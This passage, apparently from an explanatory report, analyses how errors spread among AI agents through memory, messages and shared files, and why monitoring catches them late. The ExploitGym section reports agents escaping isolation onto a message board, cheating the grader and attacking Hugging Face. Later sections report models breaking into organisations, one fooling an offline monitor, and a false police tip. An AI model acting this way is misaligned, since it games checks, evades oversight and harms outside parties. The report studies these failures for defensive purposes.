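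That drop probably overstates the damage, because the researchers picked puzzles the model had just solved, and some of those successes may have been lucky. When they repeated the test ten times on a larger set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy still fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% with it, even though the agent had studied the right answers.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the update procedure to see which part lowered accuracy. With ordinary rewriting, accuracy was 43.2%. It rose to 50.0% when the model could add lessons but not edit old ones, and to 70.0% when it also couldn't see the old lessons while writing. With raw trajectories, it was 76.6%. So old lessons were affecting new ones directly, without the intervening run that Wang and colleagues describe.

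Stored memory can also make newer models perform worse. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 as a coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete its own memory entries. It scored 78% without memory. With memory, it reached 80% at its best but fell to 68% after 400 steps. Even a single entry can noticeably hurt performance. In an online shopping test, one stored procedure led an agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying anything, and the agent did better once the researchers removed that entry.

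### Recording a run as a script

An agent that reads a bad rule might still ignore it. Some systems remove this possibility by turning a successful run into a fixed script that then runs without the model. *Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, the LOOP Skill Engine, built for tasks that repeat on a schedule.

One example is logging the weather in Beijing every half hour. The first time, a model gets the current time, calls a weather program and writes the result to a file. The engine records each tool call and replaces the parts that will change, such as the time and the weather report, with placeholders. From then on, the engine makes the same calls in the same order and fills in the current values.

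For a task that runs every 30 minutes, or 1,440 times a month, the engine cuts estimated monthly token use from 720,000 to 1,050. The average run takes 0.9 seconds instead of 7.8. In 100 replays of one script, the tools and their order never varied.

The gain in reliability is harder to judge, because recording does not by itself reduce the expected number of wrong runs. If a model has an independent 1% chance of getting each run wrong, it will almost certainly fail at least once in a month of 1,440 runs, and it will fail about 14 times on average. A recorded script depends entirely on its first run, so it has a 99% chance of never failing and a 1% chance of failing all 1,440 times. Its average is also about 14, but the failures are concentrated in the rare case where every run is wrong.

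This makes the first run worth checking carefully, since one good check protects every later run. LOOP's own check is fairly superficial. It rejects a recording that is empty, includes a tool for editing files in place, has an error word in any result or never writes a file. If the model looked up the wrong city on the first run, the recording would pass, and the log would fill up with the wrong city's weather. The 100 identical replays don't rule this out, because a wrong script would also replay identically. Wang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that LOOP permanently keeps a poor but valid first run, and suggest making a new recording from time to time.

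A correct script can also become wrong when conditions change. If the weather program switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the engine would keep writing the numbers to the same file, because it doesn't check what the tools return. When a step fails, the engine logs the error and tries again at the next scheduled time, but a change of units wouldn't make a step fail.

The scripts can't branch either, so they are unsuitable for tasks such as refunds. A recording of Monday's refund would contain two payment calls, and the script would make both for every customer, even if the service confirmed the first at once. LOOP would probably reject that recording if the timeout appeared as an error message, but that check wouldn't catch a recording in which the agent sent a refund to the wrong account.

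### Checking before storing

The simplest remedy is to store only what worked, but often the agent itself decides what worked. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), models graded their own answers to factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%.

These mistakes add up when the agent learns from the answers it approved. Asadolahi and colleagues measured this with an agent that wrote database queries. With a clean memory, 32% of its answers would be wrong. It approved 76% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones, so the share of wrong answers among those it approved would be

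(0.32 × 0.76) / (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.90) ≈ 28%.

But the agent made more mistakes when it retrieved wrong answers. Its error rate rose by about 0.38 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in the share of retrieved answers that were wrong. With 28% wrong answers in memory, its error rate would rise to about 43%, and the same calculation then gives 39% wrong answers in memory. This raises the error rate again, and the share of wrong answers in memory eventually settles at about 45%, close to the 42% that the researchers found in the agent's actual memory.

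A stronger grader helped less than one might expect because it tended to make the same mistakes as the agent. On the factual questions, even when three GPT-5.4 models agreed on a grade, they were right only 21% of the time. Evidence from outside the model was more useful. For the database agent, the researchers marked down any stored query that crashed, returned nothing or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. Accuracy rose to 56.9%, compared with 54.0% when the agent relied on its own grades and 52.4% with no memory. The gain is modest, but these checks are easy to run and need no answer key. The refund agent could similarly check the payment service's ledger before storing a refund as a success.

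Changing the instructions for writing lessons can also help. Nakayashiki replaced the separate instructions for successes and failures with a single one, which also told the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The models then chose the worse tool 3.1% of the time instead of 11.6%. Mistral Large 4 barely improved, though, so the new wording isn't reliable for every model.

A rule that passes screening may still make an agent perform worse. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen new rules for an agent on WebShop, and the agent's success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. When they gave the screened rules to an agent that was already using temporary guidance, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

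### Letting memories expire

Several agents in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, share a memory of facts about a project. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days, but the count may restart whenever Copilot successfully checks an entry and uses it. A wrong rule that agents use every day would therefore stay unless the check caught it.

The check seems to work well for facts about code, where each entry cites the code that supports it. GitHub (2026) planted false entries with irrelevant or non-existent citations, and reports that its agents found the contradictions and corrected the entries in every test. But "retry until confirmed" is advice about what to do, so an agent would have no comparable source to look up and would find nothing in the code that contradicts it.

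Users may also think they have deleted an entry when they haven't. According to the documentation for VS Code, an editor that includes Copilot, asking the agent to forget a shared memory only lowers the memory's rating. To delete it, the user has to go to the settings on GitHub.

### Writing guidance afresh

Wang and colleagues propose a design, Anti-Persistence, that stores past runs and their outcomes instead of rules. For each new task, the harness retrieves up to five similar runs and either shows them to the agent unchanged or has a model turn them into guidance. The guidance can describe actions to imitate, an overall plan or mistakes to avoid. The harness usually picks the option that has worked best on similar tasks but occasionally tries the others. It discards the guidance after the task.

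The researchers compared this design, which discards the guidance, with a version that stored it for later tasks. Llama-4-Scout solved 54.7% of the ALFWorld tasks when the guidance was discarded and 26.7% when it was stored, slightly less than with no memory. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which solved 96.0% and 92.7%, respectively. Writing guidance takes extra model calls, but the design that discards it still used the fewest calls on average of the four kinds of memory compared. It sometimes skipped writing guidance, and in some settings the agent finished its tasks in fewer steps.

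Discarding guidance loses reliable rules along with bad ones, and it doesn't fully prevent errors from recurring. Bad guidance can still lead to a bad run, which stays in memory and can lead the model to produce the same guidance next time. In the benchmarks, the simulated environment also reports whether each task succeeded, but the shop has no such check. Its memory records both double refunds as successes, so a model asked for fresh guidance would probably recommend paying again.

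The outcomes would be easier to correct than stored rules, however. If someone checked the ledger and marked the two refunds as failures, the harness could use them next time as examples of what to avoid. The rule "retry until confirmed" would remain in memory until someone found and deleted it.

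## How errors spread between agents and through shared files

Stored memory carries an error from one run into a later one, but errors also spread among agents that work side by side. An agent can accept a false message from another agent as fact, or imitate a faulty file in a shared project. Copies of one model can also make the same mistake without any contact. It matters which of these has happened, because stopping the messages doesn't prevent mistakes that the copies would have made anyway.

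### The same mistake in several copies

Suppose the shop has two agents check every refund, and each misses 10% of the faulty ones. If their misses are independent, both agents miss 10% × 10% = 1%, so 10 of every 1,000 faulty refunds get through. If they miss exactly the same refunds, the second check catches nothing new, and 100 get through.

Real checkers fall somewhere between missing faults independently and missing exactly the same ones. If each misses a share *p* of the faults, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, both miss a share *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured such correlations on forecasting questions and found about 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. If the same correlations held for refunds, and each checker missed 100 of every 1,000 faults, two copies of one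 model would both miss 71 and two different models would both miss 46. A second copy would therefore catch only 29 of the 100 faults that the first missed, compared with 90 if their misses were independent.

More copies add very little. A group of *n* agents with correlation *ρ* is equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent agents. With a correlation of 0.68, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents, and a thousand copies to less than 1.5.

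Models from different companies share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Some of this probably comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Whatever the cause, a model used as a checker is likely to approve a mistake it would have made itself. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. So although a better checker misses fewer errors, those it does miss may be ones that another good model would also miss.

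Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. By the formula above, the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli took the most common answer among 100 people as correct, and people often disagreed about these sentences. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible readings, but agreement among the nine models is still much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges.

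Agents can also fail together when they carry out tasks. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that two agents on the same model failed 39% and 37% of their missions. When at least one failed, both failed 90% of the time, compared with about 24% if their failures had been independent. The effect remained when neither agent saw the other's output, so the handoffs between some of the agents don't fully explain it. Using a model from another company reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

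Shared instructions can have a similar effect. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had coding agents write the same program from one specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. They then ran a million random inputs through the 48 versions that had passed a first screening. Two or more versions failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance, and many of these failures traced back to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. If the shop's instructions require a refund for every customer but don't mention timeouts, switching to another company's model may not prevent the error.

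Even so, correlated errors seldom eliminate the benefit of a second opinion, though they do reduce it. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote of three versions failed on 131.

It is less clear whether that second opinion should come from a different model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents written by one model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the original one. The study was small, and Song could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews, so the figures are rough.

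### Accepting a message as fact

Agents that exchange messages can correct each other's mistakes or pass them on. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which no agent tried to deceive. Three agents discussed a question after one had read a false passage that pointed to a wrong answer. The researchers compared this discussion with a majority vote among three agents that had the same information but never talked.

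When only one of the three agents was misinformed, discussion was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it lowered accuracy by 7 to 12 percentage points. The other two agents could outvote the misinformed one, but in discussion it sometimes persuaded them. Discussion raised accuracy by up to 24 points when two or all three agents had read the passage.

The misinformed agent disagreed with the group more often than other agents did, which gave it more chances to change another agent's answer, but it was no more persuasive than any other agent that disagreed. Depending on the model and the task, the other agents adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first. These figures come from three open-weight models and from passages chosen because they were especially misleading, so an ordinary mistake would probably spread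 less.

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped five honest agents with one instructed to promote an invented claim. The agents exchanged messages for ten rounds and could search a small simulated web, where the promoter also posted articles. When the researchers asked models about the claims with no other agents involved, the models accepted between 0% and 9%. By the end of the discussions, the honest agents accepted between 34% and 96%, depending mainly on the model. The average was 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and nearly 95% for Qwen3-32B, which did worse than two smaller models in its family.

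The design explains part of this. The claims were about invented things that the background pages on the simulated web never mentioned, so an honest agent that searched for evidence found articles supporting the claim and nothing against it.

In another experiment, the agents did have enough evidence to find the truth. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, showed each of five agents part of an object's movements and asked them to work out where it ended up. Two of the agents had seen the final move. When all five were honest, most of the group found the right place in 72.5% of runs. When one of the two lied, this fell to 14.2%, even though the other still told the truth.

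In a version with GPT-5.5, the liar misled the other agents even though it left before the discussion began. When it left without giving any evidence, the remaining agents found the right place in 93 of 120 runs (77.5%). When it left after making its one false statement, they did so in only about 31%, and honest agents went on repeating the statement.

### Who talks to whom

How far a claim spreads can depend on where it starts. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source and counted how many agents came to rely on it. The notice reached every agent in five of the six popular frameworks they tested for building teams of agents, including in some teams with a reviewer. In two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, the notice reached every agent when it started with the central agent. When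 it started with an ordinary worker, it reached 16% of the agents in one framework and 10% in the other.

Xie and colleagues model the spread much like an infection. In their model, each message that contains the claim has a probability *β* of convincing the agent that reads it, so an agent that hears the claim from *m* others adopts it with probability 1 − (1 − *β*)^*m*. A *β* of 0.37 best fitted their data for groups without a central agent. At that value, an agent adopts the claim 37% of the time after hearing it once and 75% of the time after hearing it from three others. All three may be repeating the same notice, in which case the extra messages add no evidence.

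In the model, a claim spreads at first roughly when *βk* is greater than *δ*, where *k* is the number of other agents each agent hears from and *δ* is the share of believers that drop the claim in each round. If each agent hears from five others and each message has a one in ten chance of convincing its reader (*k* = 5, *β* = 0.1), at least half of the believers would have to drop the claim in every round to stop it from growing. The condition is less useful for a one-way chain, where no messages return to earlier agents and the claim moves down the chain one agent at a time.

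In Yu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the pattern of communication changed how fast a claim spread but, for most models, had little effect on how many agents finally accepted it. A likely reason is that all of the agents could search the simulated web, so a claim could reach an agent that had no direct link to anyone who believed it. Restricting messages does little to contain an error if every agent reads the same files.

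Restricting messages can also make a group more fragile. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tested what happens when messages between agents go missing or arrive damaged. Agents in a flat arrangement still completed 53% of their tasks, compared with about 3% for agents in a chain or a hierarchy. Most of the advantage came from cases where the fault hit evidence on its way to a later agent, because in the flat arrangement that agent could often get the evidence by another path. Such a path could also let an agent discover that a claim is false.

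### Checking what other agents report

Adding an agent to check the others has had mixed results. Becker and colleagues added a verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. The verifier never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on moral questions for two of the three models, probably because the agents had already settled on their answers. A one-sentence warning from the start that the extra information might be unreliable worked better, raising accuracy under voting by up to 18 points when all three agents had read the false passage. The warning did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true.

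Yan and colleagues added three observers that had seen none of the object's movements. When the observers joined the discussion, the number of groups that agreed on the wrong place fell by 90%. The number that agreed on the right place also fell, because the observers made the others more doubtful without giving them new evidence. Adding observers could still be worthwhile before a payment, when an undecided group can ask a member of staff.

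Xie and colleagues built a filter that breaks each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and blocks contradictions. Some settings also let it look up outside evidence for claims it can't settle this way. The filter kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. In the shop, the harness could similarly look up the order in the payment ledger before another agent acts on a message such as "the refund for order 1042 failed."

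### A false belief about a grader

In July 2026 a false belief spread through a large group of OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the case. The agents had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of text, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files.

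These agents knowingly broke rules to get passing scores on tasks they could not solve, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. Although the misconduct was deliberate, the case shows how a premise can spread and how much work can come to depend on it.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the automated grader would also check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. The investigators believe that OpenAI never implemented this check and that the grader would have accepted the flags the agents already had.

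About ten hours after the board began, the agent that had started it passed its research to a newcomer with the same task. It said the known method was unusable because the grader was "STRICT_CAUSAL", the agents' term for a grader that checks how an agent obtained its flag. The label made the check sound like a known fact, although the agents had only inferred it from a paper. The shop's rule "retry until confirmed" had similarly lost its uncertainty.

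The newcomer became one of the main organisers. It sent hundreds of assignments, and agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to the newcomer. They believe that projects to get around the grader, including the supposed check, accounted for most of the board's activity from the evening of July 9 until the attack on Hugging Face began. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked.

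It is hard to tell how many agents took the belief from the board. Some could have read the same paper and drawn the same conclusion on their own, which would make this partly a case of correlated error. In that case, correcting the organiser might have stopped its assignments without changing what those agents believed. The agents might also have looked for another way to cheat if they had known the truth, so it would be wrong to blame the whole attack on this mistake.

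### Faults in shared files

A message usually reaches only its recipients at the time, but any agent that later opens a project can read its files. Existing code also looks like the accepted way of doing things. Suppose a coding agent at the shop writes the refund function so that every call to the payment service, including a retry, carries a new random idempotency key. The function passes its tests because the reply always arrives in them. A month later, another agent adds supplier payments by copying how the project already makes payments, so suppliers can also be paid twice if a reply is lost and the call is retried. As with the shop's stored rule, correcting the refund function doesn't correct the copy.

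Xiong and colleagues found that agents closely follow the earlier runs they retrieve from memory. Agents are likely to copy from existing files too, because a file enters the model's input as an example in the same way. Having other agents review the code may not stop the copying. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), one agent wrote code and four others reviewed it for security, correctness, efficiency and readability. The first agent then revised the code over several rounds. Security flaws became less common overall, but some kinds became more common.

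All five agents usually ran on the same model with different instructions, so the reviewers tended to miss the same flaws that the writer tended to introduce. Teams that mixed models had the same problem. The total number of flaws can therefore fall while a weakness grows, and developers who track only the number of flaws per project would not notice. However, the experiment followed new code through review, so it does not measure how often agents copy flaws from an existing project.

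Faults in plans and designs spread in a similar way. If an architect agent specifies the wrong data source, a programmer agent writes code for that source and a tester agent writes tests that expect it. Xie and colleagues corrected a planted error at different points in such a workflow. When they corrected it at step 2, an average of one round of work already contained the error. At step 6, the average was 3.9 rounds. More work will almost always be affected by the time of a later correction, so these averages are weak evidence of how hard each correction was. But by step 6, a corrected design would conflict with code and tests that still agree with each other, and an agent might take that agreement as evidence that the correction is wrong.

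Agents can keep accepting an error after its source is removed if the source's files remain. Yu and colleagues silenced the promoter halfway through some runs but left its articles on the simulated web. With the two small models they tested, acceptance at each level of plausibility changed by less than one percentage point over the remaining rounds. The promoter's articles and the agents' memories seem to have been enough to sustain it. The honest agents' own articles were probably not the main reason, because acceptance also stayed high when those agents published nothing.

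They also compared several ways of limiting the damage:

| Measure | Honest agents that accepted the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Reminder to think independently | 79.7% |
| Original web pages labelled as official | 83.4% |
| Articles refuting the claim | 57.1% |
| Correction sent to every agent | 27.8% |

The researchers used the reminder and the labels from the start, but introduced the two corrections only after the promoter had stopped. A refutation on the web helps only if an agent's search finds it, and the agent may also find articles that support the claim. Sending the correction directly to every agent avoids this problem, but more than a quarter of the agents still believed the claim. So if the shop corrects its payment code, it should also tell the agents that use the code, then check whether they have stopped following the old pattern.

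An invented package name could spread in all of these ways. A package is ready-made software that a program downloads by name, and language models sometimes make up plausible names for packages that do not exist. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so several might invent the same name independently. One agent might also recommend the name to another, or write it into a skill file that the whole team uses. Agents that would never have invented the name would then try to install the package.

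At first the installation fails, which makes the mistake visible. But public sources such as PyPI let people register unused names, so a stranger could publish harmful software under the invented name. The same instruction would then install that software without an error message. Checking that the package exists would no longer help, so the harness should allow only packages from a reviewed list that agents cannot add to.

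## Why wrong actions are noticed late

Errors that spread through memory, messages and files do more damage the longer they go unnoticed. Four numbers give a rough idea of how many wrong actions will pile up:

wrong actions before the stop = copies × actions per hour × share that are wrong × hours until someone notices and stops the agents

Suppose the shop runs 50 agents, each agent takes 12 actions an hour, and 2% of the actions are wrong. That makes 12 wrong actions an hour, which adds up to 96 over an eight-hour night when nobody is checking, and 17,280 if nobody notices for 60 days.

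Most safeguards lower one of the four factors. Running one new agent alone before starting the other 49 lowers the number of copies, and a rate limit lowers the actions per hour. Idempotency keys and read-after-write checks lower the share of actions that are wrong. Monitoring and a quick way to switch the agents off lower the hours before the errors are stopped. Halving any factor halves the number of wrong actions, but halving the copies or their speed also halves the useful work. The hours can usually be cut the most, since 60 days is 1,440 times as long as one hour.

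The harness can also cap the total by suspending refunds once the day's payments reach a fixed sum. The shop then can't lose more than that sum in a day, even if nobody notices.

The formula assumes a constant share of wrong actions, but a bad rule in shared memory can raise that share for every copy. If the share rose steadily from 2% to 4% over the 60 days, the total would be 25,920. The formula also counts all wrong actions equally, although one deleted database may matter more than a thousand misfiled emails, and it leaves out later work that depends on those wrong actions.

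### Knight Capital

Ordinary software can repeat an error much faster than the shop's agents do. In August 2012 a fault at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, traced the fault to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

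The code, called Power Peg, was part of a program that split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg counted the shares traded so that it would stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which stayed on the servers. If activated, Power Peg would now keep sending orders after filling the customer's order, but nobody found out because it was no longer used.

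In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg. It reused the order marker that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and Knight didn't require a second person to check the work. On the eighth server, the marker still activated Power Peg.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending staff emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30 and the losses began. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

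When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to the server. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, at roughly 1,500 trades a second.

Senior staff saw at the opening that a large position was building up in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen didn't display limits, send alerts or block orders, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly trace them. They looked for the cause while the program kept trading. To try to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. This raised the number of faulty copies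 in the formula from one to eight.

Much of the delay at Knight came after people had seen that something was wrong. According to the SEC, the firm needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Someone who suspects a fault in a team of agents should likewise be able to pause every copy before looking for the cause. Restoring older instructions without pausing the agents could repeat Knight's mistake, because those instructions may contain an undiscovered error.

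Knight had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. It later agreed to pay $12 million over the 2012 failure, without admitting or denying most of the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

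### Errors that raise no alarm

Ordinary monitoring software looks for crashes, error codes and slow replies, and an agent's wrong action may cause none of these. The refund agent finished normally and reported success, as agents in Li's experiments usually did after a duplicate. Each of its two payments was a valid request for a sensible amount. The mistake shows up only when someone compares both payments with the single order behind them. The SEC said Knight lacked controls such as a similar comparison between the orders entering its program and those leaving it.

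A wrong action can also look like a reasonable response to the agent's instructions. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was working through randomly selected web pages, making up example tasks for each page and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted the form, indicating that it might have information about a case. Submitting an example form would have been harmless on many other sites, so a monitor that checked only the type of action would have been unlikely to flag it.

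The recipients of a wrong action may not notice it either. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police were unaware of the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Because of the spam label, investigators were spared a false lead, but no detective saw the tip and asked who had sent it.

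Organisations that suffer real damage can miss it too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by the time it published the report, and neither had noticed the break-in. In the PyPI incident, the site's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, which stopped new installations, but Anthropic learned what its model had done only when it reviewed its transcripts.

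A customer who is refunded €160 instead of €80 may well notice, but has little reason to complain. The shop is more likely to hear about refunds that never arrived, so complaints would mislead it about which mistakes its agents make.

### How much people read

Companies that run many agents leave most of the transcript review to software, and the software often checks only some of the transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that, before the July incidents came to light, the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

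People could not have read all 141,006 runs that Anthropic's July search covered. At ten minutes per run, one person would need about 23,500 hours, or roughly twelve years of full-time work. Ten minutes would often allow only a skim, since the runs that led to break-ins each contained about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Reading a random sample is a good way to find common errors. If *n* records contain an error and a reviewer reads a random share *s* of all the records, the chance of reading at least one of the *n* is about 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. The shop's agents take 4,800 actions in an eight-hour night and get 96 wrong, so a reviewer who reads a random 1% has about a 62% chance of seeing at least one error. Rare errors are much harder to find. Only six of the 141,006 runs were part of the three incidents. A 1% sample would have included at least one of them about 6% of the time and a 10%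 sample 47% of the time, but the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

Choosing which records to review by risk is usually better. For example, the shop could have someone read every run in which an agent paid the same customer twice, and only a small random sample of the rest.

Asking a person to approve actions beforehand has the same limits. Together, the shop's 50 agents take an action every six seconds on average. Even if only one action in twenty needed approval, a staff member would get 30 requests an hour and have two minutes for each. If 2% of the requests were wrong, the approver would see an average of 49 good ones for every bad one. After a long series of sensible refunds, many people would probably start approving them without looking up the order. The shop would then have a record of human approval for each payment, but the record would be little evidence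 that anyone had checked the payment.

### Detection delays in 2026

Detection delay is the time between the first wrong action and when someone responsible recognises it. Three cases from Anthropic show that this delay can be long, even at a company that stores its transcripts and has tools to search them.

| Incident | First wrong action | Anthropic recognised it | Anthropic told those affected |
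|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Before publishing the case |
| Earliest of the incidents reported in July | April | 23–24 July | From 27 July |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | More than two months later | 7 October |

The January incident went unrecognised for at least six months, partly because Anthropic's first search missed it. The earliest incidents in the July report went unrecognised for about 12 to 16 weeks, mainly because Anthropic hadn't looked for them sooner. It found them within two days of starting to search, but it started only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

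Where the dates are known, Anthropic took much less time to tell those affected than to notice the wrong actions. It began contacting the organisations in the July report three days after identifying all three incidents, although it had still not reached one of them when it published the report. For the police tip, CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's notice to 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted the form. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing TechCrunch, says Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after its submission. If that second-hand account is right, most of the 81 days passed before Anthropic knew of the tip, and it then told the police in less than three weeks.

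Reporting laws mostly affect the second delay. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that duties to report an incident, including those in the European Union's AI Act, begin only once a company knows about it. A strict deadline could therefore discourage companies from searching their transcripts, since a company that never searches has less to report. A rule that also required regular searches would address the first delay, which is the longer one.

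These cases can't show the typical delay because they all come from one company and include only errors that somebody eventually found. An error from January that is still undiscovered in December has already gone unnoticed for longer than any case in the table, but nobody can add it until someone finds it.

### Detecting failures as they happen

Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, argues in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* for catching errors while the agent is still working. It uses "real-time failure detection" to mean automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anything unusual, and either stops the agent or alerts a person.

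How much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes of its actions, how easily someone can reverse them, and what the agent's design lets it do. An agent that summarises documents needs little, while one that makes payments, keeps a memory between sessions and chooses its own tools needs much more. Partnership on AI recommends checks before an action, during it and across a series of steps, because no single check will catch everything. The refund agent's two payments would each pass a check on their own, but a check across steps could reveal that they were for the same order.

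In the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions after it first reached the internet, so an alert at that point would have given someone time to end the run. Anthropic has since built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags a tool call, it stops the call from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

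When Anthropic tested its monitors on the recorded incidents, the new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but this is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be because Anthropic built them after it knew about the first three incidents. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped two of the three main incidents. The new offline monitors, which read the model's written reasoning after the fact, caught the others but would have missed the PyPI incident because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. That miss is a good reason for a monitor to check what a command does without relying on the agent's explanation.

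Live monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose a monitor at the shop flags 90% of wrong actions and 5% of correct ones. In an hour with 12 wrong actions and 588 correct ones, it raises about 11 real alerts and 29 false ones. If each alert takes three minutes to check, checking them all occupies two people full time. The alerts become less useful as the agents improve. If only 0.02% of actions were wrong, the monitor would still raise about 30 false alerts an hour but only one real alert about every nine hours, so staff could reasonably expect the next alert to be false.

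Flagging a possible error shortens the detection delay only if the person who receives the flag takes it seriously. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged model training environments that seemed faulty, and people decided what to do about them. In some cases the reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

A monitor that stops the agent needs to be more precise than one that only sends an alert. With a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, an agent that makes no mistakes would finish a 20-step task without interruption only 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 0.1%, it would do so 98% of the time. But a monitor made less sensitive to avoid false alarms usually misses more real errors. The checks also take time and money. A two-second check on each of 500 tool calls adds about 17 minutes to a run. Partnership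 on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents.

The monitor itself can fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal-use setting that switched off safety classifiers on traffic from Anthropic's contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The same setting switched off the logging of flagged messages, so reviewers received nothing. These were chats with people, not agent runs, but the same fault in an agent's monitor would leave the alert list empty even when the agent made errors. One precaution is to send a harmless fake error through the monitor every day and check that the alert arrives.

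Reviewing records later takes fewer resources per action and can use evidence that doesn't exist yet when the agent acts. If a delayed refund request goes through an hour after the agent has paid the refund again, a check at the time of the second payment can't detect the duplicate, but a later comparison of the ledger with the day's orders can. If the shop ran this comparison every hour instead of waiting until morning, and paused the agents whenever an order had two payments, it would find most duplicates within about an hour, and the agents would have far less time to repeat the error.

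## What an action log has to record

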